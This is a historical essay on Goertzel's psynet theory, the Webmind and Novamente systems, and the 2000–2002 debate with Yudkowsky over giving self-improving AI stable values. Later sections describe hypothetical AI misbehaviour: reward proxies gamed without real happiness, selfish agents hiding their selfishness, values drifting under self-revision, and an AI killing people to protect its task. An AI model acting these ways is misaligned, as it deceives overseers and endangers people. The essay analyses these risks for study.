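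Early reviewers did not test the theory's claims very hard either. Milan Mareš, who reviewed *Chaotic Logic* for the Czech journal *Kybernetika* in 1997, welcomed its attempt to connect human thinking with formal models. He estimated that fewer than a tenth of its subsections used mathematical formalism, and considered this a strength because it opened the subject to other readers. He listed the chapter on the cognitive equation but did not discuss whether the equation is right.

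Carl Henning Reschke's later review of Goertzel's 2001 book *Creating Internet Intelligence* was more critical. Reschke praised the book's clear account of emergence but regretted that it said so little about evolution, which might determine what happens when adaptive programs interact. This gap is surprising in a book based on the psynet model, since Goertzel had made evolution one of the network's two forces four years earlier.

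### Build the structure in, or let it grow?

The dual network also led Goertzel to propose building an AI by scaling down, which meant starting with the structure of a whole mind and then making a version small enough to run. He argued that a mind's most important feature is its overall structure, which nobody can discover by studying small pieces. He thought that most researchers, in both camps of AI, were trying to scale up by making a program work on a toy problem and assuming that a larger version would cope with the real world.

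His criticism was fair when applied to the rule-based programs, but it has held up less well for neural networks. Large language models gained much of their range of abilities because researchers trained much bigger networks on much more text, although those networks also needed a suitable overall design.

Someone who accepts the case for scaling down still has to decide how to get the structure into the machine. Goertzel described two ways:

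- **Static:** the programmers build a dual network and fill it with processes. Each node has a "governor" that checks whether the processes there have done what higher processes expected of them. If they have not, the governor mutates them and swaps them with others.
- **Dynamic:** the programmers connect the processes arbitrarily, let them act on one another, and rely on attraction to turn them into a dual network.

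He regarded these as the ends of a scale and said nobody could yet tell which point on it would work best. The answer depends partly on the size of the basin. The dynamic method has a reasonable chance from almost any start if the basin is wide, but if it is narrow, the programmers must first build most of the dual network themselves.

### Goals that the structure does not fix

If all of Goertzel's hypotheses are true, a builder could predict the structure of a successful artificial mind, but not what that mind would try to do.

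The gap comes from Goertzel's definition of intelligence, which allows almost any kind of goal. His examples range from finding a mate to building a transistor. The 1997 version of the definition requires only that a goal be complex, meaning that its scores for different situations are hard to predict in detail but show some overall pattern.

Reversing a goal does not change its complexity. Suppose one mind tries to lower a patient's fever and another tries to raise it. Every situation that scores well for the first scores badly for the second, so the two sets of scores are equally irregular and contain equally strong patterns. Both minds need to know what affects a fever, store related facts together, and have a chain of control from plan to action. A theory that predicts only structure would describe them in the same way.

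A wide basin would not help the builder choose between the two minds, because it would mean only that many starting points lead to some dual network, and both minds are dual networks. The builder would need a map of the smaller basins that lead to particular goals. The lecture notes *Self-Organization and Emergent Complex Behavior* point out that a self-organizing system cannot leave its set of attractors unless its parameters change, so a builder with such a map could in principle look for parameters that exclude the unwanted attractors. But that would require the mathematics that Goertzel said did not exist.

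The two construction methods also give programmers different amounts of influence. With the static method, they can at least write the expectations at the top of the hierarchy, and the governors will evaluate everything below by how well it meets them. With the dynamic method, the top level emerges along with the rest of the network, and whatever expectations form there become the standard for the processes below.

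## Building Webmind, 1994 to 2001: how much order had to be put in by hand

Goertzel tried the dynamic method first. In 1994 he wrote a small program in Haskell, a programming language based on mathematical functions. Its actors looked for patterns in one another, created new actors to embody those patterns, and interacted with a user. By his own account, the program did nothing interesting.

Goertzel had two explanations for the Haskell program's shortcomings. The first was that the network had been too small. Haskell could support only a small population of actors, and he thought a mind would need a far larger and more varied one, spread over many powerful computers. The second was that starting from a soup of general-purpose processes was a mistake in principle, because it mixed up evolution, the growth of a brain and learning. A baby learns with a brain that evolution has already shaped,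 whereas this program had to invent the equivalent of a brain before it could learn much. More computers would fix the first problem, but the second would require the builders to supply some of the order themselves. Over the next seven years they enlarged the network and built in more and more of its structure.

Goertzel tells most of this history himself in *Digital Intuition*, which he was still writing when the company filed for bankruptcy and he was looking for money to start another. His admissions of failure are therefore more convincing than his estimates of how little work remained.

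### From a general network to special modules

The first version of the Webmind AI Engine followed in 1997. Goertzel and Ken Silverman, the other main technical founder, designed its core and chose Java as a compromise between elegance and practicality. The program had several types of nodes, links between them, and mobile agents that travelled along the links and added nodes and links wherever they recognized a pattern. In mid-1998, funding allowed the two men to leave their day jobs and hire more programmers.

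The program soon found correlations between the news and movements in financial markets, but it also exposed two problems. Making many computers work as one network would be a very big job in itself, and a handful of general node types, link types and agents would not produce intelligence with the memory and processing power the company had.

In late summer 1998, the team therefore divided the system into a general core and modules for reasoning, language, categorization, evolutionary learning, numerical data and "psyche" (feelings and motivations). Each module had its own types of node, but they all worked on the same network, so one module could use links that another had built.

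Goertzel considered this an addition to the psynet model, not a refutation. He still thought a self-organizing network could work in principle, but he conceded that self-organization alone was not enough to build a mind. He justified the change by pointing to the brain, which has specialized wiring for vision, language and much else from birth.

By mid-1999 the modules had outgrown the core, which nobody had designed to support them. Cassio Pennachin, who ran the Brazilian office, and his engineers spent that autumn and early 2000 writing a new core with Goertzel and Silverman.

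Language caused the most trouble. The team first hoped the program would work out grammar from unlabelled text, but it did not. They then had it learn rules from collections such as the Penn Treebank, in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence. It took them until the second half of 2000 to find a form of grammar that suited both this training and learning from conversation. Goertzel thought human language was bound to be hard for a program without a human body or human surroundings, and he compared the task to asking people to learn the language of intelligent gas clouds on Jupiter.

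The team also supplied the rules of logic, many of them from Pei Wang's NARS. Goertzel believed that reasoning could emerge from simple neural dynamics, but only for someone with "a very long time to wait".

They were less sure how much causal reasoning to build in. In *Digital Intuition*, Goertzel and his colleague Jeff Pressing favour building in special techniques for finding causes in numerical data, but leaving the program to learn about responsibility from people. For example, if the program drags a file into a folder and someone then deletes the folder, it has to learn who caused the loss of the file. But in an April 2001 article, Goertzel told critics who wanted more specialized methods that causal reasoning should be learned rather than wired in. After three years of adding structure, he worried that adding much more would make the system brittle.

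The table shows how far the team had gone by then.

| Feature | What the builders supplied | What the network was to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Rules of inference | Which links to reason about, and the conclusions |
| Language | Grammar learned from marked-up text | Changes to the grammar through use |
| Dual network | Separate link types for hierarchy and association | The arrangement and strength of the links |
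| Self | A node for the word "I" | What is true of that "I" |
| Motivation | Basic feelings and first goals | Combined feelings and further goals |

### How activity moves through the network

In the software, a node represented a thing, a concept or a procedure, and a link represented a relationship. By 2001 there were about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link. Many links had two numbers, a strength and a confidence, much as statements do in NARS. In KNOW, the formal language the team devised for the Engine, "John gives the book to Mary" became three links. The first joined John, Mary and a particular object in an act of giving, which kept the giving as one fact with three terms, as in Peirce's analysis. The second recorded that the object was a book, and the third that John was its author. Each link had a strength of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9.

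Activation spreads from each node along its links. A node's recent activation determines its "importance", and more important nodes act more often. This lets them build more links, which affect where activation spreads next. Programmers don't decide in advance which nodes will become important.

The same mechanism finds associations. A node sends out a burst of marked signals, and after a while the system counts where they have arrived. If the node for "cocoa" sends out 1,000 signals, and 150 reach "Ghana" and 30 reach "breakfast", the system builds a link from "cocoa" to each and makes the link to "Ghana" five times as strong. Goertzel called the set of nodes reached a "halo". Halos also guide the reasoning module's search, since two loosely associated nodes may have a logical relation as well.

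Thoughts were attractors in the psynet model, but whether activation settled into one mattered less in Webmind. Goertzel found passing patterns of activity more useful, and noted that biological systems rarely settle into attractors either.

The dual network was also less free to arise by itself than the theory suggested. The program had similarity links, which carried activation equally in both directions, and inheritance links, which can form a hierarchy, as when "cat" inherits from "animal". It also had nodes for categories and for categories of categories. Goertzel expected a dual network to emerge from the interaction of these parts, but he attributed this partly to a "predisposition" that he and his colleagues had built in. He also suggested adding code to detect the structure and adjust the system's settings to encourage it.

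Goertzel treated the self similarly. Early versions tied the program's feelings, goals and memories closely to a single node, but the team came to think this was too centralized and spread them more widely. Goertzel still called the remaining node for "I" "disturbingly non-emergent". He hoped that a second self would form on its own in the highest categories, because they would be a rough picture of the whole network. He thought these categories could rebuild much of the "I" node if someone deleted it.

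### Central control and the MindServers

Webmind's nodes all competed for attention, but they had to share a limited number of processors. The team therefore added the Attention Broker, which applied explicit rules to tasks that needed a lot of computing time. One of its main criteria was the importance that the network had already given to each node, so it still depended partly on self-organization.

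The Homeostatic Controller adjusted the system's parameters, the numerical settings that govern its behavior. It was named after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry within safe limits. One parameter might determine how quickly a node's importance fades. If importance faded too slowly, nodes from earlier tasks would crowd out those needed for new ones, and if it faded too fast, nodes needed for the current task would lose importance before the task was finished.

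Like Minsky's B-brain, both controls could do their work without knowing whether the network's purposes were good.

In the company's last six months, the team restricted free interaction further. They had concluded that about 80% of mental processes didn't need a network in which everything could affect everything else. They planned to move these processes to "MindServers", separate programs that would each do one job, such as prediction or finding associations, with data in whatever form best suited that job. A central database would hold all the nodes and links. The open network would keep the remaining 20%, which Goertzel considered the most intelligent processes, and would still be the largest part of the system. Goertzel himself remarked that the result looked rather like a society of mind.

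Webmind was to send its slowest work to Webworld, a companion program that would run in the background on ordinary computers around the Internet. Webworld would mainly learn "schemas", which are procedures for perceiving, acting or thinking. Learning them used more computing power than almost anything else in the design.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose that a user asks, "Why did the price of cocoa rise last week?" According to the design, the system would handle the question in roughly this order:

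1. The language module splits the sentence into words, reduces them to their stems and works out the grammar. It also has to recognize that the sentence is a question to answer and not a statement to store.
2. It translates the sentence into nodes and links. If a word has several senses, it uses halos, reasoning and its model of this user to choose one.
3. The system creates a node for the question, which sends out agents to build links to other nodes, such as those for cocoa prices, recent news reports and the weather in West Africa.
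4. Activation spreads from the question's node. The system keeps this activity apart from that of other questions, so in principle it can deal with hundreds at once.
5. After a set time, it collects the relevant nodes with the most activity. These are the answer.
6. To reply in English, it needs nodes that have words attached and can form a grammatical sentence. If the answer has no such form, it looks for the closest one that does.

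The reply depends on all the links the system has built up, including those it made while working on something else, and no step in this sequence searches a list of answers. A wrong answer could therefore come from the grammar, the choice of sense, the reasoning, an old link or the settings that control how far activation spreads.

### A goal, a happiness node and a reward button

The system used the user's response to judge how well it had met its basic goal of answering queries. One measure, the number of times the user rephrased the question, is easy to collect, but it gives a bad answer a perfect score if the user gives up without rephrasing.

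Goals also directed activity inside the network. An active goal raised the activation of schemas that had served it before in similar situations. When a schema helped with an important goal, the system gave it credit and became more likely to use it again. If no existing schema worked well enough, the system was to create new ones by recombining parts of old ones, as in a genetic algorithm, and use reasoning to judge which were promising.

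Elsewhere, Goertzel wrote that the program's "Number One goal" was to be happy. A "happiness" node defined what this meant, and at first three things would raise its level:

- the happiness of the people interacting with the program
- the discovery of interesting things
- "happiness tokens", which people gave it by pressing a reward button

These sources only partly fit the goal of answering queries. Good answers usually please people, but an investor may prefer to hear that a falling share will recover. A program could also discover many interesting things while its users waited for a reply. The list contains no ranking of the sources and no rule for how the program should choose between them.

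The reward button was part of Baby Webmind, an interface the team created after its difficulties with language. Goertzel had concluded that a program could not understand words by reading alone, and had to connect them with things it could perceive and do in the company of others. Baby Webmind could directly perceive files, folders and web addresses, and perform several dozen operations on them. A person could move a file, talk about the move in a chat window, and respond to what the program did next.

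There was also a punishment button, and Goertzel wanted each button to have several strengths, so that a teacher could give a hard smack or an ordinary one. People entered their own emotions on several scales, and the program displayed the levels of its feeling nodes. He admitted this was crude compared with facial expressions but thought it conveyed about as much emotion as e-mail does.

A child's sources of happiness change as it grows up. Goertzel expected to imitate this by changing the definition in the happiness node by hand as the program matured. Later, when many Webminds had many teachers, the changes would become automatic. The builders would therefore directly control the program's main goal at first, when it was least capable, and give up that control as it became more capable.

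Baby Webmind was also meant to reduce the need to type in knowledge, but in early 2001 the team was starting to write common-sense facts in KNOW and to convert existing databases into it. Goertzel had criticized the Cyc project for relying on facts written by people. He now argued that such facts could supplement experience and speed up learning, but could never be a mind's main source of knowledge.

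### Version 0.5 and its hundreds of settings

At the start of 2001, the team completed version 0.5, the first to combine all the modules in one working system. By Goertzel's account, it could hold millions of nodes and billions of links and had dozens of types of cognitive process. He also said it was much too slow, used too much memory, and had hundreds of parameters that affected one another in complicated ways.

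A simple calculation shows why the second problem was serious. Suppose a system has 100 parameters with two possible values each. If the parameters are independent, an engineer can test them one at a time, which takes about 100 comparisons. If any parameter may change the effect of any other, the engineer may have to consider all of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations. Real systems are seldom this bad, because many parameters barely affect one another, but the engineer first has to find out which ones.

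The two problems made each other worse. Automatic tuning requires many test runs, and each run took too long. The system was also so complex that the team had to debug the code and adjust parameters at the same time. When it performed badly, they could not easily tell whether the cause was a bug, a poor setting or a design flaw.

Goertzel admitted that the parameters were "a bit of a worry". His remedy was to tune each module separately, then use those values as a starting point for the whole system. So far, the team had found that the best values for a module alone were usually at least acceptable when the modules ran together. This was encouraging for routine work, but in Goertzel's theory intelligence lay in the interaction of the modules, and tuning them separately could not show whether that interaction would produce anything new. He expected the part of the redesigned system where all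 the processes mixed freely to be almost as hard to tune as version 0.5.

The team had designed and programmed a wide range of processes for version 0.5, but the system was too slow for them to test all of these in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. Goertzel planned a redesign of three to six months to make it several orders of magnitude faster.

### Predicting markets without a mind

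The company's most impressive numbers came from finance. In the early company paper *WebMind*, Goertzel reports how often the program correctly predicted whether a market would rise or fall, and how much profit it made in a year of simulated trading. He compares a version that used only numerical data with one that also used the news.

| Market | Correct without news | Correct with news | Profit without news | Profit with news |
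|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

These are the company's own figures, from a paper promoting its product, and they are hard to believe as a guide to real trading. Anyone who could predict the direction of the Dow Jones nine times out of ten would soon be extremely rich. A program that tries many rules on past prices can find one that fits them closely but fails on new prices. The cocoa results also show that greater accuracy need not add much profit, since the news raised accuracy by more than 21 percentage points but profit by only about 11.

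Even if the figures were sound, they would not support the psynet model. The company later found that it could predict markets with a simpler program that used a few of the Engine's processes and lacked what Goertzel called its "full emergent intelligence". It also found that fairly standard methods sorted messages from financial discussion boards reasonably well and were easier to tune.

In 1998 the company assumed that its products would run directly on the AI Engine. By 2001 the Engine was too slow and needed too many computers for most of these products. It could still work out how words and concepts were related and export the results as rules, which simpler programs used like a very good thesaurus. Goertzel thought that even a finished Engine might be able to talk to only one person at a time, on hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

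### Forecasts and bankruptcy

In March 2001, Goertzel estimated that the team would complete a program capable of intelligent conversation within one to three years, though he wrote one to four a few paragraphs later. He expected the program to be able to improve its own source code one to three years after that. He admitted that earlier AI researchers had made similar claims that had not come true, but thought that better hardware and cognitive science had changed the situation.

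On the company's rough schedule, simple conversations in KNOW were due in autumn 2001 and simple English in February 2002. Version 1.0, with intelligent conversation, would follow in autumn 2002, and version 2.0, which would analyse and improve its own code, in December 2003. To prepare for version 2.0, some of the team were already converting Mizar, a large body of mathematics in a formal language, into KNOW. The program was to learn mathematics first and then use it to understand its own algorithms.

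These dates rested on Goertzel's estimate that the team had written 85 to 90% of the necessary code. That figure was a poor guide to how much work was left, because most of the remaining work was testing, tuning, teaching and making the program efficient. Version 0.5 had failed on these tasks, and nobody knew how long they would take. Goertzel also described the design as apparently complete in the same chapter where he announced "simple yet radical" changes to it.

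The company collapsed before Goertzel could find out. He blamed the fall in the market for technology start-ups, which is plausible for a firm that had depended on investors since 1998. The state of the Engine, the company's largest research project, cannot have helped, because most of the company's products could not yet use it.

Several dozen of the AI staff kept working without pay while Goertzel looked for new backers. In his April article he shortened the forecast to between 9 and 24 months, if the money arrived, and expected Baby Webmind's first moderately intelligent conversations in 2002. He thought a self-improving version would take a few years, not minutes, to become more intelligent than people.

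### Refuted, or never tested?

The history can be read as a refutation of the psynet model as a theory of self-organization, because the system needed more outside organization at every step. The small system of 1994 did nothing interesting. With the larger system of 1998, the builders concluded that general actors were not enough. After that, nearly every advance came from adding something by hand, and the last redesign took most mental processes out of the open network.

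In 1997 the psynet model already allowed for a static method of construction, in which programmers build most of the dual network themselves, so it did not require a mind to start from nothing. Goertzel also granted that the model would fit a vast number of AI systems, so the failure of one of them could hardly refute it. But a theory that fits almost any design gives an engineer little reason to prefer one design to another.

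He could also blame hardware for each disappointment, with some justification. Large language models have since learned grammar from vast amounts of text without marked-up sentences, so some of what the Webmind team put in by hand can be learned with enough data and computing power. But these models learn by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting the strengths of their connections, so although their success supports his excuse about scale, it doesn't support the psynet model's account of what a mind is.

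Version 0.5 was not a fair test of the theory's most distinctive claim, that a wide range of starting points leads to a dual network. Its builders had already supplied both kinds of link and intended to adjust the settings to favour a dual network, so getting one would have been weak evidence for the claim. They could also have blamed a failure to get one on the settings, the code or the speed.

A smaller experiment would have told the team more. Goertzel's prediction that the network could rebuild a deleted node for "I" was clear and could have been proved wrong. The team could have deleted nodes from a modest network, one at a time, and recorded which ones came back. It could then have repeated the test without the code that encouraged a dual network. These tests would have shown whether such a network maintained itself, though not whether it could think.

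The theory as a whole was therefore never properly tested, but the team tried at two sizes to get a practical system to organize itself from a few general parts, and failed at both. By 2001 Goertzel no longer hoped to do this on the hardware he had, though he still believed that the parts he was adding would eventually combine into something more.

The hand-built parts of the program were easier to inspect, which helped anyone who wanted to steer it. Goertzel said that the Engine, unlike a brain, was "transparent" because its builders could look inside and see how it did what it had learned to do, though he admitted that this was sometimes hard. The happiness node was among the easiest parts to inspect because people had written its definition. It was much harder to know what the rest of the network would do to raise the node's level, and the team had not yet been able to run all of it together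 to find out.

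## Could a self-organizing mind be given values? The argument of 2000 to 2002

Webmind's builders could define happiness for their program, but they could not know whether the definition would survive once the program learned to rewrite itself. They discussed the morality of such programs while building Webmind, but Goertzel did not work out a detailed answer until 2002, for a successor system. He developed it largely while arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had helped found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that wanted self-improving AI to turn out well for humanity.

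### What Webmind's builders said about safety

Little evidence survives from the company's own time. In the introduction to *Digital Intuition*, Goertzel mentions no precautions for the planned self-modifying version. The best evidence is a message he sent to the SL4 mailing list on October 1, 2000, after someone there asked whether he worried about runaway AI. Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's other founder, forwarded it the next day (Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*).

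Goertzel replied that he had no big concerns about AI becoming evil for reasons of its own, and worried more about evil people using it. He argued that humans are aggressive partly because they evolved among predators and prey, while programs on the Internet would have no such history and would succeed by being useful to people.

The message included an excerpt from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, in which he describes long discussions of "Webmind morality" on the company's internal technical mailing list. One idea was to program compassion by making a Webmind's happiness rise whenever it sensed that the actors it was dealing with were happy. Webminds would then want to give each other good answers and share computing resources. With no other motive, they would become "a community of morons", babbling nonsense that pleased everyone, so they would also need to enjoy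 creating patterns and satisfying users. Goertzel wrote that simulations had supported this idea but gave no details, and nobody had yet built a large network of Webminds to test it.

He saw a serious problem with it. A wholly compassionate community works better than a wholly selfish one, but a single selfish Webmind among compassionate ones has an advantage because it receives help without giving any. Others would notice this and introduce more selfish Webminds, until the compassionate society dissolved. A central authority could in theory admit only compassionate Webminds, but Goertzel thought this would never work because nobody owns the Internet. The only other answer he saw was for compassionate Webminds to shun selfish ones, even when this hurt them in the short term. But they would first have to recognize selfishness from the outside. Selfish Webminds would learn to hide the signs,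 and the community would wrongly shun some compassionate ones that behaved oddly.

Goertzel was more hopeful about self-revision. Freud had argued that civilization makes people neurotic because they have to restrain violent impulses they cannot get rid of. Webminds, Goertzel wrote, would "just rewire themselves to be less violent". This assumes they would want to be less violent. The same ability would let them remove their compassion, and the advantage of being selfish would give them a reason to.

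In that excerpt, he expected programs that could rewrite their own code to arrive in "a decade or so". By March 2001 he had shortened his forecast for Webmind to between two and six years.

### Yudkowsky's Friendly AI

A program can be dangerous without being aggressive. That autumn, Minsky suggested that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering with its work. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, was unimpressed. He thought the example showed a goal system in which a subgoal had overridden the purpose it was meant to serve, and he was working on a design to prevent that.

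Yudkowsky called his programme Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term for AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans without harming them, however intelligent it becomes. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain the AI by force.

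In his design, Friendliness is the top goal and the AI pursues everything else as a means to it. Such an AI would work on the Goldbach conjecture only because people would benefit from a solution, so killing them would defeat the purpose. It would keep itself running because it could then do more good.

Yudkowsky expected an AI with this goal to preserve it, because an AI that wants to be Friendly would judge each proposed change to its own code by whether the new version would be Friendly too. Gingell (2000), in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, quotes an early form of this argument. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that starts somewhere in "Friendly Space" and wants to stay there, and asks what force could knock it out. Matt Gingell replied that someone would first have to ground the idea of Friendly Space in something.

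Yudkowsky did not think programmers could write down every Friendly action in advance, so the AI would have to learn from people what was Friendly. He also wanted it to be able to correct its makers. Ideally, it would act in a Friendly way even if all its programmers were wrong about what that meant. According to an Alignment Forum summary, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, an ordinary goal system can correct mistakes in its subgoals, whereas his was meant to overcome mistakes in the top goal as well.

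At first, Goertzel both praised Yudkowsky's work and doubted it. Yudkowsky's book opens with a recommendation in which Goertzel, as Webmind's chief technology officer, calls it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But in his April 2001 overview of Webmind, Goertzel wrote that Yudkowsky had not considered all the details carefully enough. He described Friendly AI as a system that never changes the part of its code requiring it to be friendly. This description misses Yudkowsky's main idea, which was to rely on the AI's wish to stay Friendly rather than on protected code.

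### How a concept could drift

After Webmind closed, Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and other former colleagues began work on a new system, Novamente. Like Webmind, it consisted of nodes and links, so much of what Goertzel wrote about Novamente's values would apply to Webmind too.

On March 8, 2002, Goertzel posted a draft book section to SL4 that explained how Novamente could imitate Yudkowsky's design (Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*). Programmers would create a goal node called MaximizeFriendliness and constantly feed activation into it. They would also encourage the system to link its other goals to it as subgoals.

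Goertzel doubted that the result would be stable. Suppose the AI revises itself to stay Friendly but makes a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It will use this worse judgement to guide its next revision, and so on. Goertzel thought such mistakes were almost inevitable. Yudkowsky, as Goertzel understood him, expected that an AI able to revise itself in a sophisticated way would make too few errors for its idea of Friendliness to drift.

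The disagreement depends on whether errors point the same way and whether the AI can correct them. If each revision adds one unit of error, all in the same direction, and nothing corrects them, fifty revisions add fifty units. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total is about seven. But if the AI removes half of its existing error before each revision, the total never reaches two, even when all the errors point the same way. Small mistakes therefore need not add up if the AI can correct them. To do that, it needs something other than its idea of Friendliness to compare that idea with, which was Gingell's point about grounding.

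Goertzel considered giving the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. He thought this would be very hard to achieve because each concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. The node for Friendliness might always look the same while its meaning changed. For example, an AI might keep the rule that it must not harm people but narrow its concept of a person, so that the rule protected fewer people.

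He tentatively suggested human company as a remedy, since people who often talk to each other tend to keep the same definitions, and an AI living among Friendly humans might keep theirs. He did not claim that this would be enough, though it would at least give the AI an outside standard. But a very intelligent and persuasive AI might change how people use the word, and then the standard would drift along with the concept.

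### Basic and derived values

In May 2002, Goertzel set out an alternative in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, his fullest statement on the subject from these years. Goertzel (2002) begins by asking which moral systems are likely to survive among AIs, and how builders can make an AI likely to follow a moral system they want.

Goertzel wanted future AIs to value people, but he feared that the Earth might fill up with machines that regard humans as humans regard sheep, ants or copies of Microsoft Word. An AI far more intelligent than people might be able to create beings of human complexity with hardly any effort, so it would have little reason to treasure existing people.

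His answer begins by distinguishing general, basic values from the derived values that apply them to particular matters. Nearly all human cultures value human life, for example, but they disagree about abortion and capital punishment. They value and protect children, but ancient Greece accepted sexual practices involving boys that modern societies consider terrible crimes. Since people with the same biology differ this much, Goertzel thought it would be foolish to expect an AI built on other principles to arrive at modern Western morality by itself.

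He then considered three ways of creating a general AI. The first was to copy a human brain, but the copy would start with human values, including selfishness and aggression. The second was to evolve AIs from simpler artificial organisms. A person could choose which ones reproduced and reward compassion, though nobody knew whether this could produce complex minds. The third was to engineer the AI, as he was trying to do.

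Goertzel thought that programming moral rules into a self-organizing mind would fail because the system might delete the rules or reinterpret the words in them. If the AI could also rewrite its own code, nothing would stop it from deliberately removing the rules. He conceded that some other design might support fixed rules, but he doubted that such a system could be intelligent.

He had similar doubts about making Friendliness the top goal. This argument depends on the dual network, the structure in which a hierarchy of control and a web of associations share the same elements. It has five steps:

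1. In a dual network, the higher elements are more abstract, and they control the more specific ones below.
2. Complex systems tend towards this structure, so an AI that keeps revising itself will probably rearrange its values in the same way.
3. Values that already have this structure need less rearranging and are more likely to survive.
4. "Be good to humans" is a concrete value, and an unnatural one for a mind that is nothing like a human's, so an AI that started with it at the top would probably move it.
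5. Builders should therefore put abstract values at the top and teach the AI to be good to humans as a value derived from them.

Goertzel wrote that Yudkowsky's arrangement was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval", whereas in March he had only been unsure whether a Friendliness goal would last. He granted that his objection was not decisive, because the dual network was a hypothesis. He also accepted that real values do not form a pure hierarchy, since derived values somewhat strengthen the basic ones.

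### Easy values, hard values and the PleasureNode

Goertzel divided the basic values he wanted an AI to have into easy and hard ones, according to how easily programmers could wire them in. The easy values, which he thought a program could measure mathematically, include creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, and preserving old patterns that have proved useful. He also thought a program could fairly easily define and recognize "my own health". The hard values include preserving life, making other intelligent or living beings happy, and valuing human happiness and existence.

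Novamente implemented the easy values through the PleasureNode, which Goertzel compared loosely to the chemical and electrical signals that produce pleasure in a brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction, which programmers wired to rise when the easy values were met. More complicated goals would follow because an action that pleases the system now may reduce its pleasure later. Goertzel distinguished this pleasure from happiness, which he regarded as a complex pattern of activity across the whole system.

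He included health because his team had found that early prototypes needed a strong concern for themselves. A young system had to treat using up all its memory as bad from the start, without first working out why this would harm other beings in the long run. He thought this concern was a product of evolution in people, and that an AI might in theory do without it. Builders might be able to remove the value later, he thought.

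Programmers could not build in the hard values at the start, because a newly started AI would have no concept of life or happiness to connect to the PleasureNode. It would have to form these concepts through experience, and by then its mind might be too complex for anyone to adjust safely. Novamente spread most concepts over many nodes and links, so programmers would have trouble finding the ones that together meant "human happiness". Connecting them to the PleasureNode might also change the concept itself, and Goertzel suspected that the system would later undo the connection.

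He therefore preferred training. Teachers would directly increase the system's pleasure when it was around living beings or happy people. Over time, the system would come to value them. It would first need to recognize signs of life and emotion, probably through cameras and microphones. Novamente had none of this, and Goertzel had put the work off for at least a couple of years. He warned that without it, a system could reach superhuman intelligence and never learn to tell whether a person was happy.

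In April 2001, Goertzel listed Webmind's first basic goals as making users happy, keeping memory use at a safe level and creating new information. The last two resemble the later easy values, while making users happy is a hard one. Webmind's builders simplified the hard goal by having people enter their own emotions, so Baby Webmind did not have to recognize human happiness. But this tied the goal to what people entered, which a program could influence without making anyone happier.

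Some readers thought Goertzel had given up too early on wiring in the hard values. Philip Sutton, in *I've just read Ben's article*, agreed that general values should be at the top but argued that nobody should release an AI until its builders had found a way to wire in the critical ones. He suggested giving the AI built-in help recognizing early examples of life and happiness, then letting experience broaden the concepts. Goertzel had noted that human brains similarly contain a great deal of circuitry for recognizing faces. Sutton added that wired-in values might influence what the AI learned while young, and that this influence could outlast the values.

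Bill Hibbard, who also wrote on SL4, proposed in 2001 that simple machines should first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Builders would then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. *Magical Categories* quotes the proposal to criticize it. Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that enormous numbers of tiny mannequins with happy expressions would satisfy such a machine (reproduced in Hibbard 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

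He was criticizing Hibbard's plan, but the same problem affects Goertzel's training. If a teacher gives the system pleasure whenever it is near a smiling person, it might learn to value happy people, smiles or the teacher's signal. These usually occur together in a classroom, so the system would behave much the same there whichever it had learned to value.

### Are goals arranged like concepts?

On May 6, Yudkowsky (2002) replied to the essay in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, questioning the step from abstract concepts to high-level goals. He thought Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with the structure of events.

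Categories run from the specific to the general. Rye bread is a kind of bread, and bread is a kind of food. Goals are linked as means to ends. Someone might buy flour to bake bread, and bake bread to feed a particular child. Feeding that child is the top goal, but it is not a more abstract idea than flour, and buying flour is not a kind of feeding. A very abstract activity can also serve a concrete goal, as when an engineer studies the mathematics of vibration to keep a particular bridge from collapsing.

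According to Yudkowsky, goals tend to involve categories of middling generality, which psychologists call basic-level categories. "Chair", for example, is more general than "rocking chair", but people can still picture a chair and know how to sit on one. They can't picture "furniture" in the same way. He thought much of Friendliness was easy for people to think about at this level, and that an AI could come to see it similarly. If the key ideas turned out to be very abstract, he saw no great difficulty in keeping them stable, as long as they were continually tested against experience and the AI could connect them to concrete cases. The test might be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

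Goertzel is not known to have replied directly, but his theory offers a partial defence. In his example of kicking a ball, control does pass from a broad description to a detailed one, and a large mind probably needs something like this. But the decision at the top may be to kick this ball to that person, which is as specific as anything below it. It is at the top because the movements serve it, and the same muscle commands could serve many other purposes.

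A detail of Novamente's design supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis. In Goertzel's March draft, an inheritance link made a goal a subgoal of MaximizeFriendliness. Webmind had used links of that name to record that a cat is an animal. If Novamente used them in the same sense, one kind of link would have had to represent both "is a kind of" and "is a means to". A system that applied the same rules to both could easily draw wrong conclusions. It can safely infer that cats are living things, because cats are animals and animals are living things. The same inference can fail for means, since someone who takes a job to earn money, and earns money to travel, may have taken a job that leaves no time to travel.

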